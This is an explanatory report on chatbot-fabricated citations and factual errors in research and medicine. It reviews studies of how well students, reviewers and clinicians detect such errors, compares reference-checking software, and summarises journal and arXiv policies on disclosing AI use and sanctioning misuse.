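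The timing of the rise suggests that the delay could be longer than that. Both audits date the sharpest increase to mid-2024, about 18 months after the release of ChatGPT. Topaz and colleagues attribute this gap to publication delays, but a delay of 200 days explains less than seven months of it. The increase also began in mid-2024 on preprint sites, which post papers much sooner than journals do. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the cause was the arrival of AI search and research assistants that compile citations automatically. If so, the number of fabricated references depends on how authors use chatbots as well as on how often the models make mistakes, and it could stay high for some time after the models improve.

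## Do students, researchers and reviewers notice false information?

When a published paper contains a fabricated reference, its authors missed it, and usually reviewers and an editor did too. Little is known about how often each group notices one. Most experiments on detecting errors in academic work have tested students. The evidence on researchers comes mainly from one small survey and a few embarrassing cases.

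### Students and planted errors

For *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?* (2025), Li, Song and colleagues built a chatbot that taught introductory statistics and programmed it to make specific factual errors. The 177 participants, who were college students and adult learners, could consult it while working through practice problems. They could also use an online textbook and search engines, and were offered a small cash bonus for reporting problems with a button under each reply. They still had only about a 15% chance of reporting an error, according to Stevens' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025), a press release from Tiffany Li's university.

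The practice scores suggest that many learners believed the chatbot, though some may have noticed mistakes and not reported them. Participants who encountered errors got 25% to 30% of the practice problems right, compared with 60% to 66% in a group whose chatbot made none. The study was quasi-experimental, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, but a gap of at least 30 points is hard to explain without the errors. Undetected errors also reduced learners' confidence in their own ability, perhaps because some blamed themselves for their wrong answers.

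Some participants checked a reply only if it conflicted with what they already knew. This strategy works poorly for beginners, because someone who has never heard of a p-value knows nothing that would contradict a false definition of it. The errors lowered scores more among women and among participants who knew less about the subject. Non-native English speakers and people with less experience of chatbots were less likely to report errors, while people who trusted the chatbot less reported more. A follow-up paper, *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026), found that shorter replies helped learners detect errors of logic.

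Students find more errors when that is their only task. *Telling Students to Evaluate Does Not Make It Happen* (Fan and Chang, 2026) gave 639 Chinese undergraduates an AI-generated report of about 1,200 words with 12 planted errors: four fabricated or misattributed citations, four logical fallacies, and four conclusions that did not fit the evidence. The students had to mark and explain each error within a time limit, and they got no credit for marking the right passage for the wrong reason. On average, they caught 54% of the errors.

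That average partly reflects the test's design. In a pilot, the researchers aimed for catch rates between 20% and 80% for each type of error, and they rewrote items that were far too easy or too hard. A result near the middle is therefore unsurprising and does not show how many errors students would catch in ordinary AI text.

Before the test, in spring 2025, the students had spent four rounds writing reports, some with the model Qwen 3.0 (without web search) and some without AI. Those who had evaluated and revised whole AI drafts caught 61% of the errors, compared with 51% for those who had worked without AI, a difference of about one error out of 12. Students in the first group still used an average of 28% of their prompts to ask the model for judgements they were supposed to make themselves.

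Students who were more satisfied with their own work did not catch more errors (correlation 0.015), and neither did students who said they were good at monitoring their own thinking. Students who habitually left judgement to AI caught fewer errors. Fan and Chang did not ask students how many errors they thought they had found, so the study cannot show whether students knew how much they had missed.

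Planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than those chatbots make on their own. *VArsity* (2025) describes a class of 30 power-engineering students who looked for three real mistakes in an answer from ChatGPT (running o1, apparently without web search). Eleven students found all three and seven found none. Together, the class made 50 of 90 possible detections (56%). One student had solved the problem before looking at ChatGPT's answer, reached the same wrong result, and was then unsure what to do. Comparing the two answers could not reveal a mistake that both contained.

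Dang and Nguyen, in *Student Attitudes and Skills in a World of AI Hallucinations*, report a much lower success rate among 211 econometrics students at a British business school. The students had to identify errors in answers from ChatGPT-3.5 as part of their graded coursework, and only about 20% succeeded. (One sentence in the paper gives 20% as the share who failed, but the rest of the paper treats it as the success rate.)

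| Study | Participants | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 177 learners | Study statistics and report any problems | About 15% chance of reporting an error |
| Fan and Chang | 639 undergraduates | Find 12 planted errors | 54% of errors found |
| *VArsity* | 30 engineering students | Find three real errors | 56% of errors found |
| Dang and Nguyen | 211 econometrics students | Find errors in graded coursework | About 20% of students succeeded |

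These four results are too different to average because the subjects, errors and scoring varied, and the last row counts students while the others count errors. The 15% figure probably comes closest to normal use, because those participants were trying to learn statistics and had to decide for themselves when to be suspicious.

### Saying that chatbots make mistakes and finding them

In *Awareness, attitudes, and utilization of large language models among healthcare students*, a survey in Saudi Arabia, 75% of students acknowledged that large language models may produce incorrect information, and 72% said they would not trust their output blindly. The survey did not test whether students could find a mistake.

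Some of this caution affects behaviour. The same paper cites a randomised trial by Kıyak and colleagues in which medical students gave less weight to feedback labelled as ChatGPT's than people typically give to advice. But general distrust does not help students tell wrong answers from right ones.

*AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026) reports that students identify hallucinations either by intuition or by actively checking. It also cites a study in which medical trainees detected AI hallucinations with 55% accuracy, falling to 44.2% in complex clinical cases. Guessing would have scored about 50% if the task was to judge each answer true or false.

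People may also rarely check what chatbots tell them. Science News Explores' *Chatbots may make learning feel easy — but it’s shallow* describes an experiment in which about 800 people used a version of ChatGPT that linked to its sources. Only about one in four opened a link. The participants were not necessarily students, and they may have had little reason to doubt what they read.

### Spotting machine writing is a different skill

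People sometimes treat studies of whether readers can recognise AI-written text as evidence about whether they can recognise false text. The best-known such study in medicine is *Comparing scientific abstracts generated by ChatGPT to real abstracts* (Gao, Howard and colleagues, 2023). The researchers took 50 abstracts from leading medical journals and had the December 2022 version of ChatGPT, which could not search the web, write 50 more from the same titles. Four members of the research team, who knew that some abstracts were generated, then each sorted 25 into real and generated.

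The reviewers correctly identified 34 of the 50 generated abstracts (68%) and wrongly flagged 7 of the 50 real ones (14%). They described the abstracts they suspected as vague and superficial. All the generated abstracts reported invented results, so in this test reviewers could pick out the false data by recognising the machine's style, without identifying any false statement. The invented numbers were believable, with larger groups of patients for common diseases than for rare ones, so they gave the reviewers little help.

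Outside the experiment, a paper's style often doesn't show whether its content is true. A researcher might have a chatbot improve the English of an accurate paper, which a reader could then flag as machine-written. Another might write every sentence by hand but add a false reference from a chatbot without checking it, and the paper would still read like human work.

The same objection applies to software. A program that Gao and colleagues tested did better than the reviewers, identifying 86% of the generated abstracts and wrongly flagging 6% of the real ones. But even a perfect detector of AI writing would not show whether a reference exists. Plagiarism software does not solve the problem either, because it detects copied text, and the generated abstracts matched existing text much less than the real ones did.

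The 68% figure is also a weak guide to how well readers recognise AI writing now. It comes from four readers who knew what to look for and were judging text from a 2022 model, and newer models write much better.

### What researchers say they check

*GhostCite* includes a survey of researchers' habits. The team advertised an anonymous questionnaire on social media and emailed 300 randomly chosen authors and programme committee members from eight conferences on AI and computer security. It received 97 responses and excluded three from people who said they often copied references without checking but also said they meticulously verified every field.

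| Answer | Share | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Copy reference entries without checking them | 41.5% | 94 respondents |
| Cite papers suggested by AI without reading them | 17.3% | 75 AI users |
| Encounter hallucinated citations often or very often | 41.3% | 75 AI users |
| Do not check references thoroughly when reviewing | 76.7% | 30 reviewers |
| Have never suspected a fake reference in a submission | 80.0% | 30 reviewers |
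| Consider peer review poor at catching citation errors | 74.5% | 94 respondents |

The 41.5% figure mostly concerns entries that do not come from chatbots. When asked how they prepare references, 72.6% of those who answered said they used the "Cite" button in Google Scholar, which usually leads to a real work. Copying such entries is therefore more likely to spread wrong details than invented papers. *GhostCite* found one machine learning paper cited under the wrong title in 16 other papers, probably because a website's citation button supplied that title. The 17.3% who cite papers suggested by AI without reading them are more relevant to fabricated references, but that is only 13 people, and some of them may have confirmed that the paper existed.

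Many of the reviewers who never suspected a fabricated reference may never have seen one. If 2% of manuscripts contain a fabricated reference, a reviewer who has read 20 manuscripts has about a one-in-three chance of having seen one. It is more worrying that 23 of the 30 reviewers admitted they did not check references thoroughly.

People tend to overstate their diligence in surveys, so the true rates of careless copying and reviewing could be higher than reported. *GhostCite* acknowledges this, noting that 86.7% of participants reported verifying references even though many admitted risky habits. Its discussion also states that participants who used AI inserted invalid citations at significantly higher rates, but a questionnaire about habits cannot establish this. The sample is small and comes largely from computing, so medical researchers may behave differently.

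Noticing a suspicious reference does not always lead to a correction. In the survey, 44.4% of respondents said they would either ignore it or check it privately. Most hallucinated references in preprints survive into the journal version, but this finding is difficult to interpret because some reviewers may have had doubts and not raised them.

Nobody appears to have tested reviewers directly by adding fabricated references to manuscripts and counting how many they report. The closest experiments are trials in which clinicians received chatbot advice with planted errors. The only evidence on academic reviewers comes from their own accounts and from the fabricated references found in published papers.

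### Why a fabricated reference looks real

A language model easily produces a fake reference in the correct format, with a real researcher's name, a real journal and a title in the field's usual vocabulary. *GhostCite* gives the example of a NeurIPS 2025 paper that cited a nonexistent article, "Adaptive watermarking for source code protection" by Alex Brown and James Wilson, supposedly published in the *Journal of Software Engineering* in 2023. The names look generic to a reader who knows the article is fake, but few people would notice them in a list of 50 references.

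A recent date can also help a fake reference go unnoticed. An expert who doesn't recognise a supposed classic may become suspicious, but nobody has read everything from the past year, so an unfamiliar recent title is unremarkable. *GhostCite* tested 13 models from 2024 and 2025, with and without web search, and found that about 28% of the references dated 2000 were invalid, compared with almost 99% of those dated 2025. Some of the models had probably seen few papers from 2025 in training.

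The text of a reference reveals little about whether the work exists, so a reviewer has to look it up. At two minutes each, checking 40 references would take 80 minutes and would show only whether the works exist. The *GhostCite* team needed 16 research assistants and about a month to check 2,530 references that its software had flagged, and more than half were valid.

Reviewers are usually unpaid and already have to assess the methods and results, so most trust the author to have read the works cited. In the survey, 91.5% of respondents said authors are mainly responsible for accurate citations, while 3.2% named reviewers. Maxim Topaz, who led the *Lancet* audit of fabricated references, told ThePrint that it is unreasonable to expect reviewers to verify every reference.

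### Two cases

Topaz himself missed a fake citation in one of his papers, although he had been studying AI for 15 years. *AI hallucinations are infiltrating expert work* (Bove, 2026) reports that he routinely used AI tools to polish the grammar of his papers. In CBS News' *AI is fabricating citations in biomedical studies, researchers find*, he says that one of these tools inserted the citation, which passed several layers of peer review before an editor noticed it. Topaz was "mortified", and the experience led him to investigate how common the problem was.

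Topaz knows a great deal about AI, but that evidently did not help him spot one false title. The way he used the tool may have made it harder to notice. An author who asks a chatbot for better grammar may not expect the reference list to change, and so has a less obvious reason to check it than one who asks for sources. This is Topaz's own account of a single paper, so it can't show how often editors catch what reviewers miss.

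In the other case, the two coeditors and the deputy editor of the *Journal of Further and Higher Education* published an editorial on academic freedom in their own journal in May 2026. At least nine of its 31 references were to nonexistent articles or had the wrong journal or authors, according to Retraction Watch's *Editors of higher education journal coauthor editorial with fake references*. One credited John Skrentny, a professor at the University of California, San Diego, with an article in a journal to which he says he has never submitted anything.

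Some of these errors would have been easy to find. Many of the Google Scholar links in the reference list led to a page saying the article could not be found, and others led to articles by different people. Another error required closer reading. The editorial paraphrased a real article by Melanie Baak and colleagues but attributed the passage to a nonexistent paper by Brendan Cantwell, a higher education researcher. A reader who knew the subject might have found the passage accurate and had no reason to doubt its source.

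Journals often publish editorials without outside review, so this may not have been a failure by reviewers. The publisher, Taylor & Francis, asked the authors for information to verify the references, but their replies did not resolve its concerns. It retracted the editorial on 12 November 2026 (Retraction Watch, *Publisher retracts editorial by education journal’s editors for fake references*, 2026). Fake references can be a sign of AI use, but the editors could not explain how theirs got into the article.

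## What helps people find the errors?

Web search and a caution in the prompt can stop a chatbot from making some errors, but readers have to catch the rest. Expressions of doubt, highlighted passages, links, training, a second model's opinion and reference-checking software might help them. An aid helps if people reject more wrong answers without also rejecting more right ones. This is a better test than whether people say the aid makes them more careful, which they often do.

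General suspicion fails this test. In an experiment on information search, *The Decision to Verify* (2026) found that trust in the chatbot improved people's accuracy when its answer was right and reduced it when the answer was wrong. Suppose that a remedy leads people to reject g more of every hundred wrong answers, but also c more of every hundred right ones. If a share e of all answers are wrong, the remedy improves people's accuracy only when:

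e > c/(g + c)

With a gain of 10 and a loss of 5, more than a third of the answers would have to be wrong for the gain to outweigh the loss. The formula weights both mistakes equally, although accepting a wrong dose usually does more harm than double-checking a right one.

### Expressions of doubt

In September 2023, researchers gave 404 American adults eight yes-or-no medical questions and let them search the web. Most participants also saw answers attributed to a fictional search assistant. These answers came from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, a chatbot with web search, and half of them were wrong. For one group, half of the answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me". Another group saw impersonal versions, such as "It's unclear, but it seems like".

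People who saw the first-person phrases got 72.8% of the questions right, compared with 63.9% for those whose assistant never expressed doubt. The impersonal phrases produced a smaller gain, to 67.9%, which could be due to chance. People with no assistant scored 74.2%, mostly by searching for themselves, so the first-person phrases offset most, but not all, of the harm done by an assistant that was wrong half the time.

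In the first-person group, people rejected 52.0% of the wrong answers that expressed doubt and 43.6% of those that did not. They accepted 89.2% of the right answers that expressed doubt and 92.2% of the others. By the formula, an 8.4-point rise in wrong answers rejected outweighs a 3.0-point fall in right answers accepted if more than 26% of the answers are wrong. The impersonal phrases raised rejection of wrong answers by 15.2 points but lowered acceptance of right answers by 11.7, so their threshold is 43%.

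The researchers added the phrases at random, so answers with "I'm not sure" were no more likely to be wrong than the others. A well-calibrated chatbot should do better, because the threshold applies only to the answers that express doubt. If 40% of those are wrong, the first-person phrase helps, even if the chatbot is rarely wrong overall. Developers may still be reluctant to add the phrase, because people who saw it were less willing to use the assistant again. Vaguer signals such as tone and disclaimers are less useful, since neither had a consistent effect in Denecke and Gabarron's survey.

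A system can also show its confidence as a chart. Lester, Rowell and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists' Reaction Time and Decision-Making*. Thirty pharmacists checked photographs of pills with help from an image-recognition system, not a chatbot, and half of them saw a chart of the system's certainty. The system approved the wrong drug twice for each pharmacist. Those who saw the chart caught 25 of these 30 mistakes (83.3%), while the others caught 23 of 30 (76.7%). Lester and colleagues call the chart a safeguard, but the difference between the groups is only two catches.

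The evidence for a drawback is stronger, with 900 decisions in each group. When the system correctly approved a prescription, pharmacists with the chart accepted the approval 94.1% of the time, compared with 99.2% for those without the chart. The chart did help when the system recommended rejecting a prescription, rightly or wrongly. Overall accuracy was 93.1% with the chart and 94.2% without it. A pharmacy might still prefer the chart, because an unnecessary second check takes seconds and the wrong drug can injure someone.

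A system can also withhold its advice when it is unsure. According to *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), this reduces the harm from automation bias overall but causes clinicians to miss more of the cases they are looking for (false negatives).

### Highlighted passages

Highlighting shows a reader which sentence to check. *The Performance-Perception Gap in Hallucination-Risk Visualization* (Kamei, Sakata and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of it with 12 people in Japan. GPT-5 wrote documents about fictional companies and answers based on them, and the researchers had false or unsupported statements inserted into most of the answers. Participants then had five minutes to answer each set of three multiple-choice questions about the documents, which they could open.

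| Display | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| No highlighting | 78.1% |
| Doubtful sentences in one colour | 84.4% |
| Separate colours for contradicted and unsupported sentences | 87.5% |
| Two colours plus a written explanation | 86.9% |

All three kinds of highlighting helped, but the differences between them could be due to chance. Participants still tended to rank the displays with more information as more useful. They opened the documents about 12 times per 20 answers with two colours, but only 9 times when the display also included an explanation. Some said the explanations saved them effort, so they may have read these instead of the documents. The second colour added about 11% to the time people took.

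The highlights were unusually accurate, perhaps because GPT-5 both wrote the material and looked for the errors. It flagged all 104 problem sentences and only 19 of the 501 sound ones. In a follow-up test, the researchers reversed the labels on half of the answers. Participants got 78.6% of the questions right with the reversed labels and 90.0% with the original labels. The two sets used different questions, but the result suggests that a poor detector could cancel out the benefit. Kamei and colleagues did not measure how often highlighting led people to reject a true sentence.

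Highlights can also mark the facts that support an answer. In *HoT* (2025), 63 students checked answers to arithmetic and reading questions, and these highlights made them faster. Speed alone is a weak reason to recommend highlights, because people can also reach wrong verdicts faster.

### Links and searching

Links to sources can help people judge both right and wrong answers. In August 2024, researchers gave 308 American adults difficult yes-or-no questions and a fictional assistant's answers, half of which were wrong. Some answers came with an explanation written by GPT-4o, some with three links, and some with both. Participants could open the links but were told not to search the web.

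| The answer came with | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| Links | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| An explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Both | 79.9% | 23.1% |

Explanations made people more likely to accept any answer, right or wrong. Participants opened a link only about a quarter of the time, and 189 of the 308 never did. When they opened one, they rejected 37.0% of the wrong answers, compared with 24.2% when they ignored the links. The people who clicked may have been more careful anyway. They still accepted most of the wrong answers, although the links led to real and mostly accurate pages. The rejection rates are low partly because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong.

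Better evidence supports searching for the answer oneself. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Catch Me if You Search*, showed 560 American adults nine answers from GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1. Three were true, three slightly false and three badly false. One group saw only the answers, another also saw three Google results, and a third had to run a search. Participants rated each answer from 1 (completely inaccurate) to 5 (completely accurate).

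| Answers | No search results | Google results shown | Own search |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 3.98 | 3.99 | 4.16 |
| Slightly false | 3.66 | 3.37 | 3.42 |
| Badly false | 3.01 | 2.65 | 2.63 |

Both kinds of search lowered the ratings of false answers without lowering those of true ones. People who searched for themselves also rated true answers higher. But they rated slightly false answers 3.42 on average, above the middle of the scale, so many subtle errors probably went unnoticed.

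These conditions were favourable because about 91% of the search results contained a correct answer. Nahar and colleagues cite earlier work in which poor search results left people worse off than if they had not searched. A search for bixonimania, an invented disease, could have had that effect while the fake reports were online.

In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues tested whether explanations written by a language model or a search engine better helped people check claims. In their experiment with 80 people, those who read the explanations were faster than those who used the search engine and about as accurate, but they relied too much on the explanations when these were wrong.

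### Second opinions from other models

If two models give different answers, at least one is usually wrong. When three chatbots each gave a different title for Adam Kalai's dissertation, a reader could tell that at least two of the titles were wrong without knowing the right one.

The coloured warning lights in Qazi and colleagues' trial applied this idea by showing the average of three other models' ratings. The 7.6-point gain may not be entirely due to these second opinions, because the same doctors also saw ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy. The doctors' scores also combine cases where ChatGPT made errors with cases where it was right, so the doctors could have done worse on the latter despite the overall gain.

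Asking a model the same question twice can expose errors, but it also casts doubt on some correct answers. Kalai and colleagues withheld GPT-5's answer whenever two attempts disagreed, which removed about two-thirds of the wrong answers and one in seven of the right ones. They applied this rule automatically to short factual questions, so people who compare long medical answers by eye may do worse.

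Agreement between models is weaker evidence than disagreement, because models can learn the same mistake or find the same bad page. Contradictions within a single answer can also reveal errors. In the experiment with links, one wrong answer stated that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave population figures that put the share at about half. People rejected 30.3% of the wrong answers whose explanations contradicted themselves, compared with 16.7% of those with consistent explanations.

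### Training, checklists and deciding first

There is little direct evidence that training in AI use helps people find errors. Training did not fully protect the doctors in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* or those in the trial of warning lights. Neither trial measured how much the training helped or whether it led doctors to reject more correct answers.

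Practice finding errors looks more promising, because the Chinese undergraduates who had revised whole AI drafts later caught more planted errors than those who had worked without AI.

A list of error types to look for may also help. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), scholars reviewed a model's answers to questions about academic papers. The model had cited page 13 of a ten-page article and table 19 of an article with four tables. Without guidance, the scholars rarely noticed false citation details, and one did so only because the model had got that scholar's own name wrong. When they used a list, five of them found such mistakes. The group was too small to measure how much the list helped, and a list could also lead people to see errors that are not there.

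Some researchers advise people to form their own opinion before reading the chatbot's. According to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, clinicians deferred more to an AI system when they saw its suggestion first. But *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* tested advice on whether two photographs show the same person and found that delaying the advice did not significantly improve overall performance. People who chose not to see the advice did better when it was wrong and worse when it was right. Deciding first therefore seems most useful to people who already know the subject well.

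### How reference checkers work

Software can check thousands of references much faster than a person can. A typical checker works in four steps:

1. It extracts each entry from the paper and splits it into title, authors, year, journal and any identifier, such as a DOI.
2. It searches several indexes, such as Crossref, OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar, because no single index covers everything.
3. It compares the title, authors and year with the closest record.
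4. It flags entries that do not match, and a person checks them.

Each automatic step can create false alarms. The software may garble a title as it reads a PDF, or an index may lack an old book. The year may differ because the author cited a preprint but the index lists the journal version.

In July 2026, Badalova and Mayr compared five checkers on 104 references from three documents. They had checked every reference by hand and found problems with 33, including nonexistent works, wrong authors and broken DOIs.

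| Checker | Problem references caught (of 33) | Sound references wrongly flagged (of 71) | Share of flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 | 47% |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 | 48% |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 | 51% |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 | 31% |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 | 47% |

RefChecker missed only one problem reference but flagged half of the sound ones. HalRef flagged 75% of the sound references and 73% of the problem ones, so its flags were no better than chance. HalRef's developer built it for papers in one conference's format, which may explain the poor result. The test was small, and 26 of the 33 problem references came from a single document.

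Newer systems raise fewer false alarms. *CITEANCHOR* (Tong, Nie and Zhang, 2026) describes a checker that first works out whether an entry is a paper, a book or a web page, since each needs different evidence. It looks up any identifier, then searches the indexes, and searches the wider web only if these produce no plausible match. It then classes each detail as matching, contradicted or missing from the record, so that an incomplete database record does not count against a sound reference. Simple rules settle the clear cases, and a language model judges the rest.

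Tong and colleagues tested the system, CiteAnchor, on 3,356 references from real papers. Of these, 467 were to nonexistent works or had serious errors.

| Checker | Problem references caught (of 467) | Sound references wrongly flagged (of 2,889) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna without search | 120 (26%) | 54 (1.9%) |
| GPTZero | 338 (72%) | 1,358 (47.0%) |
| CiteAudit with Gemini 3 Flash | 444 (95%) | 149 (5.2%) |
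| CiteAudit with GPT-5.6 Luna | 361 (77%) | 120 (4.2%) |
| CiteAnchor with GPT-5.6 Luna | 378 (81%) | 54 (1.9%) |

A chatbot without search is a poor reference checker. GPT-5.6 Luna missed about three-quarters of the problems when it worked that way. CiteAnchor raised the fewest false alarms of the systems that search, but CiteAudit with Gemini caught more problems. The results for GPTZero and for CiteAudit with Gemini come from CiteAudit's developers, who had a stake in the outcome.

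A web page that repeats a reference does not prove that the work exists. One entry in the test cited a supposed survey of ways to deploy language models efficiently. Its identifier led to a different paper, and no index contained the title. CiteAudit, running on GPT-5.6 Luna, still accepted the entry after finding a page that gave the same title and authors.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose a publisher uses software to check 10,000 references, 10 of which are fabricated. The software catches 9 of the 10 and wrongly flags 1% of the other 9,990, or about 100. Only about one in 12 of the roughly 109 flags is correct. Although the software is accurate, sound references are so much more common than fabricated ones that even a small error rate produces far more false alarms than correct flags.

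A plausible rate for biomedical papers is one fabricated reference in 1,000, which lies between the *Lancet* audit's figure for late 2025 (one in 7,700) and Zhao and colleagues' estimate for August 2025 (one in 370). At that rate, the test results above imply that about one in 24 of CiteAnchor's flags would be right, and about one in 520 of RefChecker's. These estimates are rough because both tests counted wrong details as well as fabricated works, and ordinary papers may contain fewer references that are hard for the software to check.

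In real audits by Sakai and colleagues and by Denny and colleagues, too, most flags did not lead to a hallucinated reference.

The software in the example is still useful, because a person has to check 109 references instead of 10,000. At two minutes each, that takes under four hours instead of more than 300. But a journal should not reject papers because of flags alone. If the software has a 1% chance of wrongly flagging each sound reference, independently of the others, about a third of papers with 40 sound references will get at least one flag.

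### Why a real paper can still be the wrong source

Reference checkers examine only the entry in the reference list, so they cannot show whether a paper supports the claim it is cited for. Tong and colleagues acknowledge this limit for CiteAnchor. For example, one author cited the review of focus groups as recommending three groups per study. A checker would accept that reference whether or not the review makes that recommendation, because the review exists and its details are correct.

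Software could in principle compare a claim with its source, but it would need the full text, which is often behind a paywall. It would also have to judge meaning, such as whether a description of common practice amounts to advice. People find this hard too, including the physicians who were misled by citations in the CORA study.

### Checking a medical answer

This procedure is for questions that can wait. Someone with severe or sudden symptoms should call a doctor or emergency services, because ChatGPT Health underestimated the urgency of about half of the emergencies in its test.

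1. Clinicians should write down their own diagnosis before they read the chatbot's. The evidence is mixed, but clinicians who saw an AI suggestion first deferred to it more.
2. Look for expressions of doubt and for contradictions. Both helped people reject wrong answers, but a confident, consistent answer can still be wrong.
3. Ask the question again in a new conversation, or ask another model. Disagreement is a reason to keep checking. Agreement does not settle the matter, because models can share a mistake.
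4. Search for the claim on the website of a health agency or hospital. Of the remedies tested, searching for oneself has the best evidence, because it lowered people's ratings of false answers and raised their ratings of true ones.
5. Open the page and find the sentence that supports the advice. In the experiment with links, most people never opened one, and many who did still accepted wrong answers.
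6. Ask a pharmacist or doctor before changing a medicine or dose. People who searched still rated slightly false answers as more accurate than inaccurate, so a search can miss a small but dangerous error.

### Checking a reference

1. Search for the exact title in PubMed, Crossref or another index. A web page that merely repeats the reference is not enough, as the supposed survey of language models shows.
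2. Open the DOI or other identifier and confirm that it leads to the same title. The survey's identifier led to a different paper.
3. Compare every author's name. Tong and colleagues traced 252 faulty references to a real work, and in 73% of them only the authors were wrong.
4. If software flags the reference, check it by hand before deleting it or accusing anyone. When fabricated references are rare, most flags are false alarms.
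5. Open the work and find the passage that supports the claim. The checkers described above skip this step, so a reference can pass all of them and still be an unsupported citation.

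## What rules have journals, universities and health bodies adopted?

Most publishing rules make authors responsible for anything a chatbot contributes to their papers, and many require them to disclose its use. Few require journals to look up the references. Penalties range from a correction to a one-year ban from the preprint server arXiv. In medicine, much guidance relies on clinicians to review the AI's output, although they often miss its errors.

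### Disclosure

Many medical journals follow the recommendations of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE). The committee added a section on AI in January 2026 (ICMJE, 2026). *Use of AI by Authors* says journals should require authors to disclose at submission whether they used tools such as chatbots or image generators. Those who did should describe how in both the cover letter and the paper. *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing* adds that they should name the tool and state its purpose.

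Other bodies also ask authors to disclose AI use. In *Authorship and AI tools*, the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises editors and publishers, tells authors to do so in the methods section or a similar part of the paper. arXiv requires authors to report any significant use of text-generating AI. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine learning conference, announced in August 2025 that authors must disclose any use of a language model and that it could reject papers that broke the rule. The European Commission's non-binding guidelines on generative AI in research, first issued in March 2024, also call for disclosure of substantial use.

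Few authors seem to comply with rules on disclosing AI use. *How Often Researchers Disclose Use of AI in Their Papers* (2026) summarises two studies of manuscripts submitted to JAMA Network and BMJ journals, in which 3.3% to 5.7% of authors disclosed using AI. Actual use was probably much higher. Even if only 20% had used AI, fewer than a third of those users would have disclosed it. According to RheumNow, some authors don't disclose because they fear that editors will judge their work unfairly, and others are unfamiliar with such disclosures.

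Even an honest disclosure may not help an editor find a false reference. At the JAMA journals, 68% of disclosures were for using AI to correct or refine language. ICMJE's *Editors’ Role in Ensuring Responsible Use of AI* says that spelling and grammar checks are generally acceptable and that editors should consider AI-generated content in the context of the work. But Maxim Topaz's fabricated citation came from a tool he was using to polish his grammar. An editor told only that he had used AI for grammar would have had little reason to check the references.

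### Responsibility and limits on use

ICMJE, COPE and arXiv all bar AI tools from authorship. ICMJE and COPE explain that a tool cannot take responsibility for the work. ICMJE tells authors to review AI output carefully because it can be "incorrect, incomplete, or biased". It also requires full citations for quoted material and bars authors from citing AI-generated text as a primary source. On arXiv, everyone who signs a paper takes full responsibility for all of it, including any incorrect references that a co-author took from a chatbot.

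The main limits on use protect confidentiality. ICMJE says editors and reviewers should not upload a manuscript to an AI system that cannot guarantee confidentiality unless the authors have explicitly agreed. JAMA is stricter and lets nobody enter manuscripts or reviewers' comments into external AI platforms, RheumNow reports. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), a major funder of medical research, has barred its peer reviewers from using generative AI to assess grant applications since 2023.

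These limits are reasonable, but they could stop a reviewer from pasting a suspicious manuscript into an online reference checker. Tay, who heads data services at Singapore Management University's library, lists several checkers that run on the user's own computer, which would avoid the problem.

### Checking before publication

The ICMJE tells authors to check the accuracy of their work before submission. It tells editors to ask authors about AI use and to remember that some will not admit it. Neither duty includes looking up the references, so authors and editors could meet both duties and still publish a paper that cites nonexistent works.

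A Taylor & Francis spokesperson told Retraction Watch that the publisher sends articles with suspicious references back to their authors. It usually rejects an article if such references make up more than a small proportion of the list or seriously affect the article's integrity (*One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis*). PLOS said in May 2026 that it was exploring screening across all its journals. IOP Publishing already checks for hallucinated references at submission and has a person verify the results, according to ALPSP's *Citation manipulation is on the rise*.

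Returning an article lets the author fix an honest mistake, but a careless author could delete only the reference the publisher flagged and resubmit without checking the others. A publisher could reduce this risk by asking for a link to every cited work and the passage that supports each important claim.

Topaz and his coauthors want publishers to check references automatically before peer review and to screen papers they have already published. The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn* also lists proposals to add integrity information to article records and to create a separate category for fabricated references in research integrity databases. A warning in the record could keep later authors from copying a fabricated reference from a published paper.

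### arXiv's one-year ban

In May 2026, Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, announced a standard penalty for authors when there is "incontrovertible evidence" that they did not check AI output in their submissions. His examples, quoted by 404 Media, include hallucinated references and leftover chatbot comments, such as an instruction to fill in a table with real numbers. arXiv bans these authors for one year. After that, a reputable peer-reviewed venue must accept their papers before they can post them on arXiv.

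arXiv can sanction authors for a single instance of AI misuse, but a section chair has to confirm the offence and authors can appeal, according to The Next Web. Dietterich told Nature that arXiv had already punished breaches of its code of conduct but had no standard sanctions for misuse of AI until recently. It publicised the new sanctions as a deterrent. arXiv announced them in a thread on X rather than on a formal page on its website, as Tay points out, so some authors may not have seen the announcement.

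In July, arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, described a more flexible version of the rule to CERN Courier (2026). Authors can request reinstatement after the suspension, and arXiv then requires peer-reviewed work only for some offences, typically for three submissions. Dietterich had mentioned no exceptions or end date in the announcement.

arXiv finds suspect papers with a detection algorithm and through complaints from readers. It usually holds all co-authors responsible, as long as they agreed to be on the paper. For teams of thousands, which are common in particle physics, it lets the collaboration identify and punish whoever posted the paper without clearance, though arXiv may suspend that person too. This is sensible, because few of the others could have checked the reference list. But a co-author on a ten-person paper may have had little to do with the references either,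 and could still get the full suspension.

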